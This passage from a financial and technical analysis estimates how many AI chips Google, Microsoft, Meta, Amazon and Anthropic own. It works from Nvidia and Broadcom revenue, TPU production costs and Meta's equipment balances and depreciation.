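Rounding doesn't explain the Blackwell gap, because the model's 2.54 million GPUs contain about 5.1 million dies, which Huang would hardly have rounded up to 6 million. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set its Blackwell prices too high. By a rough calculation, both would have to be true. The 300,000 extra Hoppers represent about $8.4 billion at $28,000 each. Epoch AI's Blackwell total consists of 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s, at an average price of about $39,400. At that price, $8.4 billion would buy another 213,000 Blackwells, less than half of the missing 460,000. To reach 3 million, the average price would also have to fall to about $36,000. The average could be that low if buyers took more B200s than Epoch AI assumes, or more of the slightly cheaper chips sold outside the large racks.

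Another of Nvidia's unit figures is harder to use because it was probably a peak rather than an average. The company said that by April 2025 hyperscalers were deploying almost 1,000 NVL72 racks a week, which would be up to 936,000 GPUs over a 13-week quarter. But Nvidia earned $23.9 billion from hyperscalers in the quarter to July 2025, according to a slide it published in 2026. Even if they had bought nothing but these racks, they would have paid only about $25,500 per GPU, far below any estimate of the rack price per GPU.

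### Why Nvidia's largest listed customers may not own the chips

Nvidia's filings list its largest customers without naming them. In the quarter to July 2025, "Customer A" provided 23% of its revenue and "Customer B" 16% (Fortune, 2025). Analysts put Microsoft's share at around a fifth, which is close to Customer A's but doesn't prove that Customer A is Microsoft.

The listed percentages cover direct customers, which buy from Nvidia itself. According to *Segment Information*, a section of Nvidia's annual report, these include server manufacturers, distributors and system integrators as well as cloud companies and AI developers. If a cloud company orders servers from the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, and Foxconn buys the GPUs, Foxconn is the direct customer and the cloud company is an indirect one. About 20% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026 came from customers with headquarters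 in Taiwan, and Epoch AI presumes that Foxconn provided a large part of it. Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-center revenue from these Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

Hudson Labs reports that only one direct customer accounted for more than 10% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026, at 16%. Over the half-year, three customers exceeded 10%, at 16%, 15% and 13%. The largest direct customer's quarterly share had been 23% a year earlier, but the fall doesn't show that any hyperscaler's share of Nvidia's sales had shrunk, because it could also have happened if hyperscalers had spread their orders over more server makers.

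Some indirect customers also account for at least 10% of revenue each, but Nvidia doesn't name them either. It estimates their purchases from order information, product specifications and its own sales data, so it doesn't know exactly where some of its chips end up.

### Assigning shares to the hyperscalers

Nvidia's remarks about groups of customers are more useful than its list of direct buyers. Nvidia said several times in 2025 that large cloud providers made up about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI assumes that this group is Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and that the figure includes chips they bought through server makers. Meta is a large buyer but not a cloud provider, so its purchases would not be included in that half.

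Epoch AI uses two sets of estimates to divide the group's total among companies. Bloomberg's analysts estimated the companies' shares of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025. The research firm Omdia estimated how many Nvidia AI chips each company bought in 2024. Epoch AI converted Omdia's counts into revenue shares by assuming that the five companies together made up 45% of Nvidia's revenue.

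| | Bloomberg, share of total revenue | Omdia, chips bought in 2024 | Omdia, converted to revenue share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 18% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 8.4% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 7.4% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 6.3% |
| Oracle | not given | 125,000 | 4.7% |

The two sets of figures agree closely, but only on the buyers' relative sizes. Epoch AI chose the 45% to fit Bloomberg's total, so Omdia's figures can't confirm how much the five buyers bought altogether.

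The estimates also have to be converted from shares of Nvidia's total revenue to shares of its data-center revenue. The total includes products such as gaming GPUs, which hyperscalers don't buy in large numbers. Data centers made up about 88% of the total in 2024, so dividing by 0.88 turns Microsoft's 19% into about 21%. After averaging and rounding, Epoch AI gets 11% for Meta and 8% each for Amazon and Google.

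A statement from Meta suggests a somewhat higher share. In January 2024, the company said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year, about 50% more than Omdia's estimate. That would be about 12.5% of the roughly 2.7 million Hoppers that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in 2024. Meta never confirmed that it carried out the plan.

For 2025, these shares added up to only 37% for Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and Oracle presumably had less than 8%, so the four large cloud providers fell at least five points short of the 50% that Nvidia reported. To narrow the gap, Epoch AI raised Amazon and Google to about 9% each and Oracle to 7–8%. It left Microsoft at 21% and raised Meta to about 13% based on Meta's capex.

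Amazon's and Google's in-house chips could have replaced some of their Nvidia purchases. But Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks by January 2025, according to The Information. Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that Amazon or Google accounted for 5% or less of Nvidia's revenue in 2025. It also doubts that either reached 15%, since that would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta.

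### Nvidia's new customer categories

In 2026 Nvidia began publishing a regular breakdown of its data-center revenue into two categories, with figures going back to February 2024. "Hyperscale" covers public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise" covers the remaining data-center customers, including neoclouds. A few months later Nvidia moved one unnamed company into Hyperscale, citing a change in its business model, and restated the earlier quarters.

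| Quarter to | Nvidia's remark at the time | Hyperscale, first version | Hyperscale, restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | cloud providers, roughly 45% | 40% | 51% |
| January 2025 | large cloud providers, about 50% | 54% | 56% |
| April 2025 | large cloud providers, just under 50% | 45% | 57% |
| July 2025 | large cloud providers, about 50% | 58% | 59% |
| January 2026 | hyperscalers, slightly over 50% | 54% | 68% |

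The first version of the Hyperscale figures conflicts with some of Nvidia's earlier remarks. For the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia put large cloud providers alone at just under 50%, but Hyperscale, which should also include Meta, came to only 45%. The older group must have contained at least one buyer that the first version left out of Hyperscale. The company that Nvidia later moved into Hyperscale is an obvious candidate. With its purchases included, Hyperscale exceeds the older cloud-provider figures by six to nine percentage points in every quarter through July 2025, which leaves room for Meta's purchases.

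If that explanation is right, Epoch AI's shares for 2025 are slightly too high, because it divided the whole 50% among four companies. Adding Meta brings the total to 59–60%, but Hyperscale made up 55% of data-center revenue from February to October 2025 in the first version of the breakdown. Scaling all five shares down equally would put Microsoft at about 19% and Meta at about 12%, closer to the 18% and 11% that Epoch AI calculated directly from the two companies' capex.

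Subtracting one version from the other also gives the moved company's purchases, which total $29.5 billion from February 2024 to April 2026. The purchases were very uneven, with $0.3 billion in the quarter to July 2025 and $8.4 billion in the quarter to January 2026.

The investor Gene Munster thinks the company is SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to Benzinga (2026), he estimated that SpaceX accounted for about 5% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026 and roughly 3% in the quarter before. Three percent would be $2.4 billion, but the moved company bought $5.2 billion in that earlier quarter, or 6% of revenue. Either Munster's estimate was too low or he has the wrong company.

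The chip counts fit SpaceX better. The company had bought $15.9 billion of data-center products by October 2025. At Epoch AI's prices, the compute portion would buy roughly 700,000 H100e, assuming purchases up to January 2025 were Hoppers and later ones were Blackwells. Epoch AI separately estimated xAI's fleet at 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, based mainly on how much data-center capacity was running. The revenue-based estimate should be higher because it includes chips that xAI hadn't yet installed.

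### Correcting for bulk discounts

A company that accounts for 21% of Nvidia's revenue gets more than 21% of the chips if it pays less per chip than other buyers. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5–10% less than neoclouds for Hopper and Blackwell servers.

Let P be the full price of a chip, d the hyperscalers' discount and h their share of the market. Hyperscalers pay P(1 − d) and everyone else pays P, so the average price is:

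average price = h × P(1 − d) + (1 − h) × P = P(1 − h·d)

The number of chips a hyperscaler gets per dollar, relative to the average buyer, is the average price divided by the hyperscaler's price:

correction = P(1 − h·d) ÷ P(1 − d) = (1 − h·d) ÷ (1 − d)

If hyperscalers buy half of the chips (h = 50%), a 5% discount makes the average price 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or 1.026, times the price they pay. A 10% discount raises that ratio to 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or 1.056. For example, if the full price is $40,000 and hyperscalers pay $36,000, the average price is $38,000. A hyperscaler with a budget of $10 billion can then buy about 278,000 chips, while dividing the budget by the average price gives about 263,000.

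In this formula, h is the hyperscalers' share of chips, but Nvidia's 50% is a share of revenue. The correct formula for a revenue share r is 1 ÷ (1 − d(1 − r)), which gives 1.026 and 1.053. The difference is too small to matter here. It matters more whether neoclouds are typical of Nvidia's other customers. Nvidia supports neoclouds to avoid depending on a few powerful buyers, so neoclouds may get better terms than ordinary companies.

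In the October 2025 example, Nvidia sold about 1.05 million GPUs, excluding the H20, which US hyperscalers have no reason to buy. At a 21% share, the estimate for Microsoft is 221,000 GPUs, and the discount correction raises it to 227,000–233,000. An 18% share would lower the estimate by about 32,000, far more than the 6,000–12,000 the correction adds.

### Nvidia's figures for late 2026

Nvidia's data-center revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to Nvidia's results. Hyperscale accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Revenue in Nvidia's other data-center category nearly tripled to $47.5 billion. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, had said in August that customers other than hyperscalers would make up roughly half of the data-center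 business, according to Fortune (2026).

Applying the 2025 customer shares to 2026 would therefore overestimate how many chips the five hyperscalers bought. In the quarter to July 2026, Hyperscale made up 55% of data-center revenue, including the company that Nvidia had moved into the category. If that company is SpaceX and Munster's 5% is right, the five hyperscalers and any others in the category made up about 49% of data-center revenue. Epoch AI's figure for the five's combined share, 59–60% for most of 2025, would then overstate their purchases by about a fifth.

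Prices are also less certain because Nvidia has begun selling a new generation, Vera Rubin. Rubin brought in $20 billion in the October quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). If compute was again 80% of data-center revenue, and Rubin's $20 billion was all compute, the rest of the compute revenue would pay for about 1.5 million B300s at the 2025 price. Rubin would add 400,000 GPUs at an illustrative price of $50,000, or 290,000 at $70,000, for a total of 1.8–1.9 million. The real number could be lower, because higher memory prices may have made the B300 more expensive.

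Nvidia rarely gives unit figures for named buyers, but on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, it said that Amazon's cloud division would deploy another 2 million GPUs by about July 2028. Spread evenly over eight quarters, that is 250,000 per quarter, or about 14% of the rough total for October 2026, compared with Amazon's estimated 9% share in 2025. The 250,000 would be a smaller share if Nvidia's sales keep growing. If Nvidia was counting dies, as Huang did with Blackwell, the number of GPUs would be half as large, or about 7% of the October total.

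*With Jensen Huang back as CEO* (Estrada, 2026) cites press reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating Nvidia's accounting practices. The focus of the investigation is unclear, and it doesn't imply that Nvidia did anything wrong. Estrada also describes how Nvidia has helped AI startups obtain financing to buy its chips. This makes demand harder to judge, but it doesn't distort the chip count as long as Nvidia delivers the hardware. If Nvidia recorded a sale in the wrong quarter, however, the model would count those chips too early or too late.

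## How are Google's TPUs and other in-house chips counted?

Nvidia's revenue doesn't cover the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it has, and TPUs have no list price because Google only rented them out until 2026. But Google pays Broadcom, a US chip company, to supply them. Broadcom turns Google's architecture into a physical design and places the manufacturing orders with the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Broadcom publishes its AI revenue, and Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs from that revenue.

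Nvidia's prices can't be used to estimate what these chips cost their owners. A TPUv7 costs Broadcom about $4,600–5,500 to produce, not much less than the $6,400 that a B200 costs Nvidia, but Nvidia adds a far larger margin. Amazon pays even less for its Trainium2, because it owns the chip designer Annapurna Labs and its outside design partners reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from the TPU.

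| Chip | Price to the data-center owner | Chips per $1 billion | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | $37,200 | 27,000 | 67,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 190,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 250,000 | 160,000 |

These prices cover only the chip, not the rest of the server or the network, and they leave out what Google and Amazon spend on their own chip designers. Even so, Google gets almost three times as much peak computing power per dollar from a TPUv7 as from a B200. An analyst who priced Google's 2025 TPU purchases at the B200's price would count about 340,000 chips, but the real number was probably around 2 million.

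### Google's share of Broadcom's revenue

Broadcom's AI revenue was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024, which ended about two months before the calendar year did. That total includes networking chips, and Broadcom's executives have said that custom accelerators make up 65–70% of it, or $8–8.5 billion. Google and Meta were the two main buyers, and Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom that year. Epoch AI subtracts Meta's spending and gets $7–7.5 billion for Google. If Meta spent some of its money on networking chips, Google spent slightly more on accelerators than this estimate.

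The estimate for 2025 is less direct. Broadcom's AI revenue was very close to $20 billion, so if accelerators made up 65% of it, they brought in about $13 billion. Google's capex grew by roughly 75% that year, and if its TPU spending grew at the same rate, it reached $12–13 billion. Analysts estimate that Google provides about 90% of Broadcom's accelerator revenue, which would be about $12 billion. The $13 billion figure is hard to believe unless accelerators made up more than 65% of AI revenue, because it would leave no accelerator revenue from Meta.

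### What Google pays for a TPU

To estimate how many TPUs the spending bought, Epoch AI adds up the cost of making one chip of each generation. The largest items are the processor, the high-speed memory beside it, and the packaging that joins them. Power components, circuit boards, assembly and testing make up the rest. The processor's cost depends on TSMC's price for a silicon wafer, how many chips fit on it, and what fraction of them work.

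Broadcom then adds its margin, which Epoch AI puts at 50–65%. The evidence for this range is mixed. In early 2024 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall margin, then about 75%. In 2025 the company said they earned less than that, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026 Tan rejected a suggestion that the margin was 45–50%. For a chip that costs $5,000 to make, a 50% margin gives a price of $10,000 and a 65% margin gives $14,300.

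| TPU | Design priority | Manufacturing cost | Price to Google | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | low-cost inference | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 |
| v5p | training | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 |
| v6e | low-cost inference | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 |
| v7 | training | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 |

Inference means running a finished model. One semiconductor research firm gives prices close to these medians for the three older chips, but only $8,000 for the v7. Another analyst puts the v7 at $13,000, and The Information reported $12,000.

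### Splitting the total by generation

The last input is the production mix, the share of each chip generation in a quarter's output. It has a large effect on the count. In 2025, $12.5 billion would have bought Google 3 million v6e chips but only 1 million v7s.

Google doesn't publish its mix of TPU generations. Nvidia's executives regularly comment on theirs, but for TPUs Epoch AI relies mostly on launch dates and conversations with experts. It concludes that factories switch quickly from one TPU to the next, whereas Nvidia sells old and new generations side by side for several quarters. In the low-cost line, the v6e replaced the v5e around the end of 2024, and in the training line, the v7 began to replace the v5p in late 2025.

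Using this mix, Epoch AI estimates that Google took delivery of roughly 2 million TPUs in each of 2024 and 2025. As a rough check on the prices, the 2024 total implies about $3,600 per chip, which would fit a mix of 70% v5e and 30% v5p. The 2025 total implies about $6,250, more than the median price of either the v6e or the v5p, so either v7s were already a noticeable part of Google's purchases or the true number was somewhat above 2 million.

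### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026, Epoch AI (2026) revised its TPU model after experts commented on the production mix and Broadcom's margins. The new version assumes that production shifted to newer chips sooner. For example, it assumes that v5e production ended by the end of 2024 and that the v6e dominated output by early 2025. The revision raised the estimated computing power of TPUs by 36%, but the estimated number of chips by only 5.28% and their estimated total cost by 2.73%.

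The cost barely changed because Broadcom's revenue largely determines it, but the computing power that Google got for the money did change. The average TPU in the new version is about 29% more powerful than in the old one. For example, at the median prices, $1 billion buys 370,000 v5e chips or 244,000 v6e chips. If we assume for illustration that the v6e is four times as fast, the 244,000 v6e chips supply 2.6 times the computing power of the 370,000 v5e chips.

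The small increase in units probably came from Epoch AI lowering the upper end of its margin range for the years after fiscal 2023 from 70% to 65%. At the midpoints of the two ranges, this lowers the estimated price of each chip by about 6%, so the same revenue corresponds to about 6% more chips. The change in mix may even have reduced the count, since newer chips cost more.

The revision barely changed the estimated number of TPUs. The mix of TPU types can affect estimates of computing power more than Broadcom's revenue or Google's share of it, both of which Epoch AI knows to within about 10%.

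### Google's total fleet

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. TPUs account for almost 4 million of that, with an interval of 3.1–4.5 million. Before the revision, the same TPUs would have counted as about 2.9 million H100e, below the current interval.

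The remaining million or so H100e fits estimates of Google's Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. Google's 8–9% share of those sales would come to 1.0–1.2 million. TPUs therefore make up at least three quarters of Google's computing power.

TPUs make up a smaller share of Google's chip spending than of its fleet. If Google provided 9% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, it paid Nvidia about $18 billion, or around $15 billion excluding networking, but it spent only $12–13 billion on TPUs. An analyst who divided the fleet between TPUs and GPUs according to spending would badly underestimate the TPU share.

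Epoch AI finds that Google had more computing power than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its TPUs. This ranking probably holds despite uncertainty about the production mix. Even with TPUs at the low end of their estimated interval, Google would have over 4 million H100 equivalents. Microsoft's estimated 21% share of Nvidia's sales comes to about 2.7 million, and its AMD chips are unlikely to make up the difference.

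### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon is the only one of these companies that has given a fairly exact number. In February 2026 it said it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips "landed". "Landed" could mean delivered or running, and the figure seems to date from early February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI uses 1.4 million for the end of 2025 and suggests an error of perhaps 10%. A Trainium2 has about 66% of the peak speed of an H100, so the chips amount to roughly 920,000 H100 equivalents.

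Until then, Epoch AI had estimated 2.5 million. It had started from two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, which belong to a program called Project Rainier that supplies Anthropic. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that they held about 1 million Trainium2 chips between them. Epoch AI then scaled this up to Amazon's whole fleet:

all Trainium2 = chips at the two campuses ÷ (campuses' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2)

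Epoch AI put the campuses' share at 70–85% and Anthropic's share at 60–90%. The formula gives 2.5 million chips with both shares at the low end and 1.35 million, close to Amazon's figure, with both at the high end. Anthropic must therefore have been using nearly all of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, or the campuses held fewer than Epoch AI thought. Its estimate of the chips at the campuses may have been quite good, but small errors in the two shares could still have nearly doubled the total.

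The 1.4 million doesn't include Amazon's older accelerators, Trainium1 and Inferentia. Estimates of how many of these Amazon added in 2024 range from 200,000 to 1 million, so its total count of in-house chips could be anywhere from 1.6 million to 2.4 million. The high total is 50% larger than the low one, but it represents only about 16% more computing power, because each older chip has about 30% of the computing power of a Trainium2. The count also excludes Amazon's newest chip, Trainium3. Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make about 180,000 of them in 2025.

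### Meta's own chips and AMD's GPUs

Meta designs an accelerator called MTIA with Broadcom's help. In March 2026, Meta said it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of these chips. Most are probably early versions with a small fraction of the H100's computing power, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its totals, along with Microsoft's in-house chips. If Meta had 300,000 MTIA chips, each a tenth as powerful as an H100, they would add just 30,000 H100e.

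This omission will matter more if Meta's plans go ahead. According to Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Broadcom's September 2026 earnings call, Broadcom will deliver three generations of MTIA chips by the end of 2027. Broadcom expects Meta to deploy 3 gigawatts of these chips through 2028.

AMD sells its GPUs to outside customers, as Nvidia does, but it has fewer large buyers. Its AI GPUs brought in just over $5 billion in 2024. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about 50% of the MI300X chips, AMD's main model that year, while Microsoft bought 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch AI treats the shares for Meta and Microsoft as high estimates, because it would be unusual for two customers to buy 80% of a product. For 2025, it uses a range of 30% to 60% for Meta's share.

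At $10,000–15,000 per MI300X, $5 billion would buy 330,000 to 500,000 chips. Half of that is 170,000 to 250,000, comparable to the 224,000 Nvidia chips Omdia attributed to Meta in the same year. The number of MI300Xs was probably somewhat lower, since AMD also sold other models. Still, an estimate of Meta's fleet based on Nvidia's revenue alone could miss a large part of what Meta bought in 2024.

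### Anthropic's TPU orders

Epoch AI assigned every TPU to Google through 2025. Anthropic was already using TPUs, but it rented them from Google's cloud business. In December 2025, Broadcom CEO Hock Tan revealed that Anthropic was the customer behind a $10 billion TPU order (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Anthropic's orders reached $21 billion by early 2026. Epoch AI assumes that few or none of these chips arrived in 2025, because in December Tan mentioned only orders, not deliveries.

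Dividing $21 billion by the $12,000 Google pays for a v7 gives 1.75 million chips, which is almost certainly too many. Broadcom planned to supply Anthropic with 1 gigawatt of TPUs in 2026. Epoch AI assumes each v7 needs about 1,700 watts, including the computing equipment around it, so 1 gigawatt would power roughly 600,000 chips. That would be 10–20% of the TPUs analysts expect for 2026.

Dividing $21 billion by 600,000 chips gives $35,000 per chip. The orders probably include other hardware or cover more than 1 gigawatt, unless Anthropic pays far more per chip than Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* treats the price paid to Broadcom as the cost of a TPU, but warns that this comparison is fair only while Google is the only direct buyer.

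A chip count derived from power also depends on the wattage assumed per chip. For a later 3.5-gigawatt deal, heise online's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs* assumes 1,000 watts per chip, which is close to the power draw of the chip alone, and arrives at 3.5 million TPUs. At 1,700 watts per chip, the same deal would cover only 2.1 million.

The TPUs in the first gigawatt will legally belong to a separate company, AI XPV Platform, rather than to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how the company borrows from investors, buys complete racks of TPUs, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Investors led by funds under the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion of debt. Epoch AI had earlier expected Anthropic to buy the TPUs directly. The chips won't appear among Google's assets, although Google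 designed them.

### What Anthropic received in 2026

Broadcom has begun delivering chips to Anthropic but hasn't said how many. Epoch AI took a remark by Tan in March as a sign that deliveries might have started in January, and set a loose upper limit of 250 megawatts, or about 150,000 chips, for the first quarter. In the quarter to early August, Broadcom delivered the v7 "in high volume to both Anthropic and Google", according to Statementdog's transcript of the call. It expected to speed up shipments to Anthropic in the following quarter and still planned to deploy the full gigawatt in 2026.

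The financing suggests a slower schedule. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion of the $34.5 billion by summer 2027. If payments keep pace with deliveries, some of the hardware will arrive well after 2026, unless the debt covers much more than 1 gigawatt. Anthropic may therefore be leasing anything up to 600,000 of these TPUs, or 1.4 million H100e, by the end of 2026.

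Broadcom's revenue has also become a poorer guide to Google's purchases. In the August 2026 quarter, custom accelerators made up 73% of Broadcom's $16.7 billion of AI revenue, or $12.2 billion. That is about as much as Google spent on TPUs in all of 2025, but it also includes Anthropic's TPUs and OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño. Broadcom now has six custom accelerator customers and doesn't publish what each one spends, so subtracting Meta's spending no longer isolates Google's. Some future TPUs won't appear in Broadcom's accounts because the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek is working with Google on a version called the v8t.

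Broadcom's revenue forecast gives a rough check on how many TPUs it could supply in fiscal 2026. The company expects AI revenue of $58 billion. If accelerators make up 73% of that, or about $42 billion, the total is enough for 3.5 million chips at $12,000 each. Some analysts forecast over 4 million TPUs for the year. To reach that number, Google would need to have bought many cheaper chips, such as the v6e, especially since part of the $42 billion comes from other customers' designs. Rising memory costs make the higher forecast harder to reach.

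Tan expects Anthropic to deploy another 5 gigawatts of TPUs in 2027, which would make Anthropic Broadcom's largest customer for custom accelerators. If an analyst still assigned every TPU to Google, Anthropic's chips would then make up more of that year's total, by value, than the chips Google itself bought from Broadcom.

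## What do equipment balances and depreciation charges reveal?

Capital spending and chip sellers' revenue both measure purchases over a period. The size of a fleet also depends on what the company already owned and what it has since scrapped or sold, and the balance sheet reflects both. Accountants connect one balance sheet to the next with a roll-forward:

closing gross balance = opening gross balance + additions − retirements

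Additions are the cost of everything added to the equipment balance during a period, and retirements are the original cost of everything removed from it. The closing balance equals the opening balance plus additions minus retirements. US companies publish both balances but usually not additions or retirements, so outsiders have to estimate one to find the other.

### What Meta added and retired

Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter to March 2026, gives these balances in billions of dollars:

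| | December 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and network assets | 98.0 | 106.0 | +7.9 |
| Buildings | 55.6 | 58.8 | +3.3 |
| Construction in progress | 50.5 | 61.0 | +10.5 |
| Land and all other property | 29.6 | 30.4 | +0.8 |
| Total, gross | 233.7 | 256.3 | +22.5 |
| Accumulated depreciation | 57.3 | 61.5 | +4.2 |
| Total, net | 176.4 | 194.8 | +18.4 |

Meta's cash spending understates its additions for the quarter because the company received a lot of equipment that it hadn't yet paid for. It paid $19.0 billion for property and equipment. If additions were only that much, retirements would be 233.7 + 19.0 − 256.3, or about minus $3.5 billion, which is impossible. Meta's unpaid bills for property stood at $16.0 billion at the end of March, up from $9.3 billion a year earlier.

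Accumulated depreciation gives a better estimate, because a company takes it off the books when it retires the equipment:

depreciation removed with retired assets = opening accumulated depreciation + charge for the period − closing accumulated depreciation

Meta charged $5.7 billion of depreciation on its property in the quarter, so it removed 57.3 + 5.7 − 61.5, or $1.5 billion, of accumulated depreciation. The retired equipment originally cost $1.5 billion if it was fully depreciated, and more if some of it still had book value. The estimate covers all of Meta's property, because the company doesn't publish accumulated depreciation for servers alone.

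A company can also remove equipment from the balance without scrapping it. In March, Meta moved $1.5 billion of data-center assets, mostly land and unfinished construction, out of property and equipment. It plans to contribute them to a third party that will help develop the sites.

Adding both amounts to the $22.5 billion rise in the gross balance gives additions of about $25.5 billion for Meta, a third more than it paid in cash. An analyst who estimated chip purchases from cash spending would have missed about a quarter of the equipment added.

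MarketBeat lists $69.7 billion of equipment purchases and $18.6 billion of depreciation and amortization for Meta in all of 2025. About $18 billion of the latter was depreciation of property, and the rest was amortization of intangible assets such as patents. Meta's accumulated depreciation rose by $14 billion over the year, from $43.3 billion to $57.3 billion, so Meta removed about $4 billion of accumulated depreciation when it retired assets. The cash shortcut would have given retirements of only $0.6 billion.

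### An upper limit on chips entering service

Meta's reported server and network assets grew by $29.6 billion in 2025. If all the equipment it retired was fully depreciated servers, Meta put about $34 billion of servers and network equipment into service that year. Even if Meta had spent all of that on AI systems, at a full price of $45,000 per chip, it would amount to about 750,000 chips.

This limit can test the estimate of 440,000 to 690,000 GPUs for the same year, which is based on Nvidia's revenue. At $45,000 each, 690,000 GPUs would cost $31 billion. That would leave only about $3 billion for ordinary servers, AMD accelerators, Meta's own chips and the rest of its network. The top of the range looks too high, unless Meta paid less than $45,000 per GPU or many of the chips were not yet in service at the end of the year.

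Meta may well have had chips that were not yet in service. Its construction in progress, which mixes servers with unfinished buildings, was $26.8 billion at the end of 2024, according to edgar.tools, and more than doubled to $61.0 billion by March 2026. Every 10% of the March balance that consists of AI systems equals $6.1 billion, or about 136,000 chips at $45,000 each. An estimate of chips owned should include some of this balance, but an estimate of chips running should not. In the March quarter, the increase in construction in progress equaled more than 40% of Meta's additions, so a large part of the new spending had not yet produced working capacity.

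These balances also go out of date quickly. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) puts Meta's capex, including principal payments on finance leases, at $34.9 billion for the September quarter. Capex on the same basis was $19.8 billion in the March quarter.

### Implied life

Depreciation charges give another view of the same equipment. Dividing the cost of the equipment by the yearly charge shows how many years the company is in effect spreading the cost over:

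implied life = average gross depreciable balance ÷ annual depreciation

Depreciable assets exclude land, which companies never depreciate, and construction in progress. For Meta's servers and network assets in the March 2026 quarter, the average balance was $102.0 billion and the depreciation charge was $4.38 billion, or $17.5 billion at a yearly rate. Dividing the balance by the yearly charge gives an implied life of 5.8 years.

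| Period | Server balance | Charge, yearly rate | Implied life |
|---|---|---|---|
| March quarter 2025 | $68.4 billion (opening) | $10.5 billion | 6.5 years |
| Full year 2025 | $83.2 billion (average) | $13.4 billion | 6.2 years |
| March quarter 2026 | $102.0 billion (average) | $17.5 billion | 5.8 years |

All three results are longer than the five and a half years that Meta assumes for most of its servers. Timing explains some of the gap, since equipment that arrives late in a period raises the average balance but adds little to the depreciation charge. But even the opening balance for the March 2026 quarter gives 5.6 years, so timing doesn't explain all of it.

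Fully depreciated servers that are still in use also lengthen the implied life, because they count toward the gross balance but not the depreciation charge. If they were the only cause of the gap in the March 2026 quarter, Meta would have just under $6 billion of them. An estimate of the fleet based on depreciation alone would omit them.

Expected resale value has a similar effect. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) points out that a company that plans to sell its equipment early should subtract the expected resale value before it calculates the charge. Suppose a company buys $60 billion of servers, plans to use them for three years and expects to resell them for 40% of their cost. It depreciates $36 billion over three years, or $12 billion a year. Dividing the $60 billion cost by the annual charge gives an implied life of five years, although the company plans to keep the servers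 for only three.

### How a longer life hides equipment

Some companies disclose a depreciation charge without a matching equipment balance. An analyst can then estimate the cost of the equipment by multiplying the charge by the assumed useful life. The estimate will be wrong if the company has changed the useful life and the analyst hasn't noticed.

Servers that cost $60 billion produce a depreciation charge of $12 billion a year if the company spreads the cost over five years, but only $10.9 billion if it extends the period to 5.5 years. An analyst who still assumes five years multiplies $10.9 billion by five and gets $54.5 billion of servers, which is 9% too low, though the company has the same chips as before. At $45,000 per chip, the missing $5.5 billion would be about 120,000 chips if all the servers were AI systems.

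That example assumes new servers. For equipment already in service, the company doesn't go back and recalculate earlier charges. It takes the remaining book value and spreads it over the remaining part of the new life:

new yearly charge = remaining book value ÷ (new life − age)

| | New servers | Servers two years old |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| Remaining book value | $60 billion | $36 billion |
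| Yearly charge on a five-year life | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Years left after the change to 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| New yearly charge | $10.9 billion | $10.3 billion |
| Cost inferred by assuming five years | $54.5 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Cost inferred by assuming 5.5 years | $60 billion | $56.6 billion |

For the two-year-old servers, an analyst who assumes a five-year life gets an estimate that is 14% too low. An analyst who knows about the change and uses 5.5 years still gets one that is 6% too low. The error grows with the servers' age at the time of the change. If they had been four years old, the new annual charge would be $8 billion, and the analyst assuming five years would infer $40 billion of equipment, a third less than the true amount.

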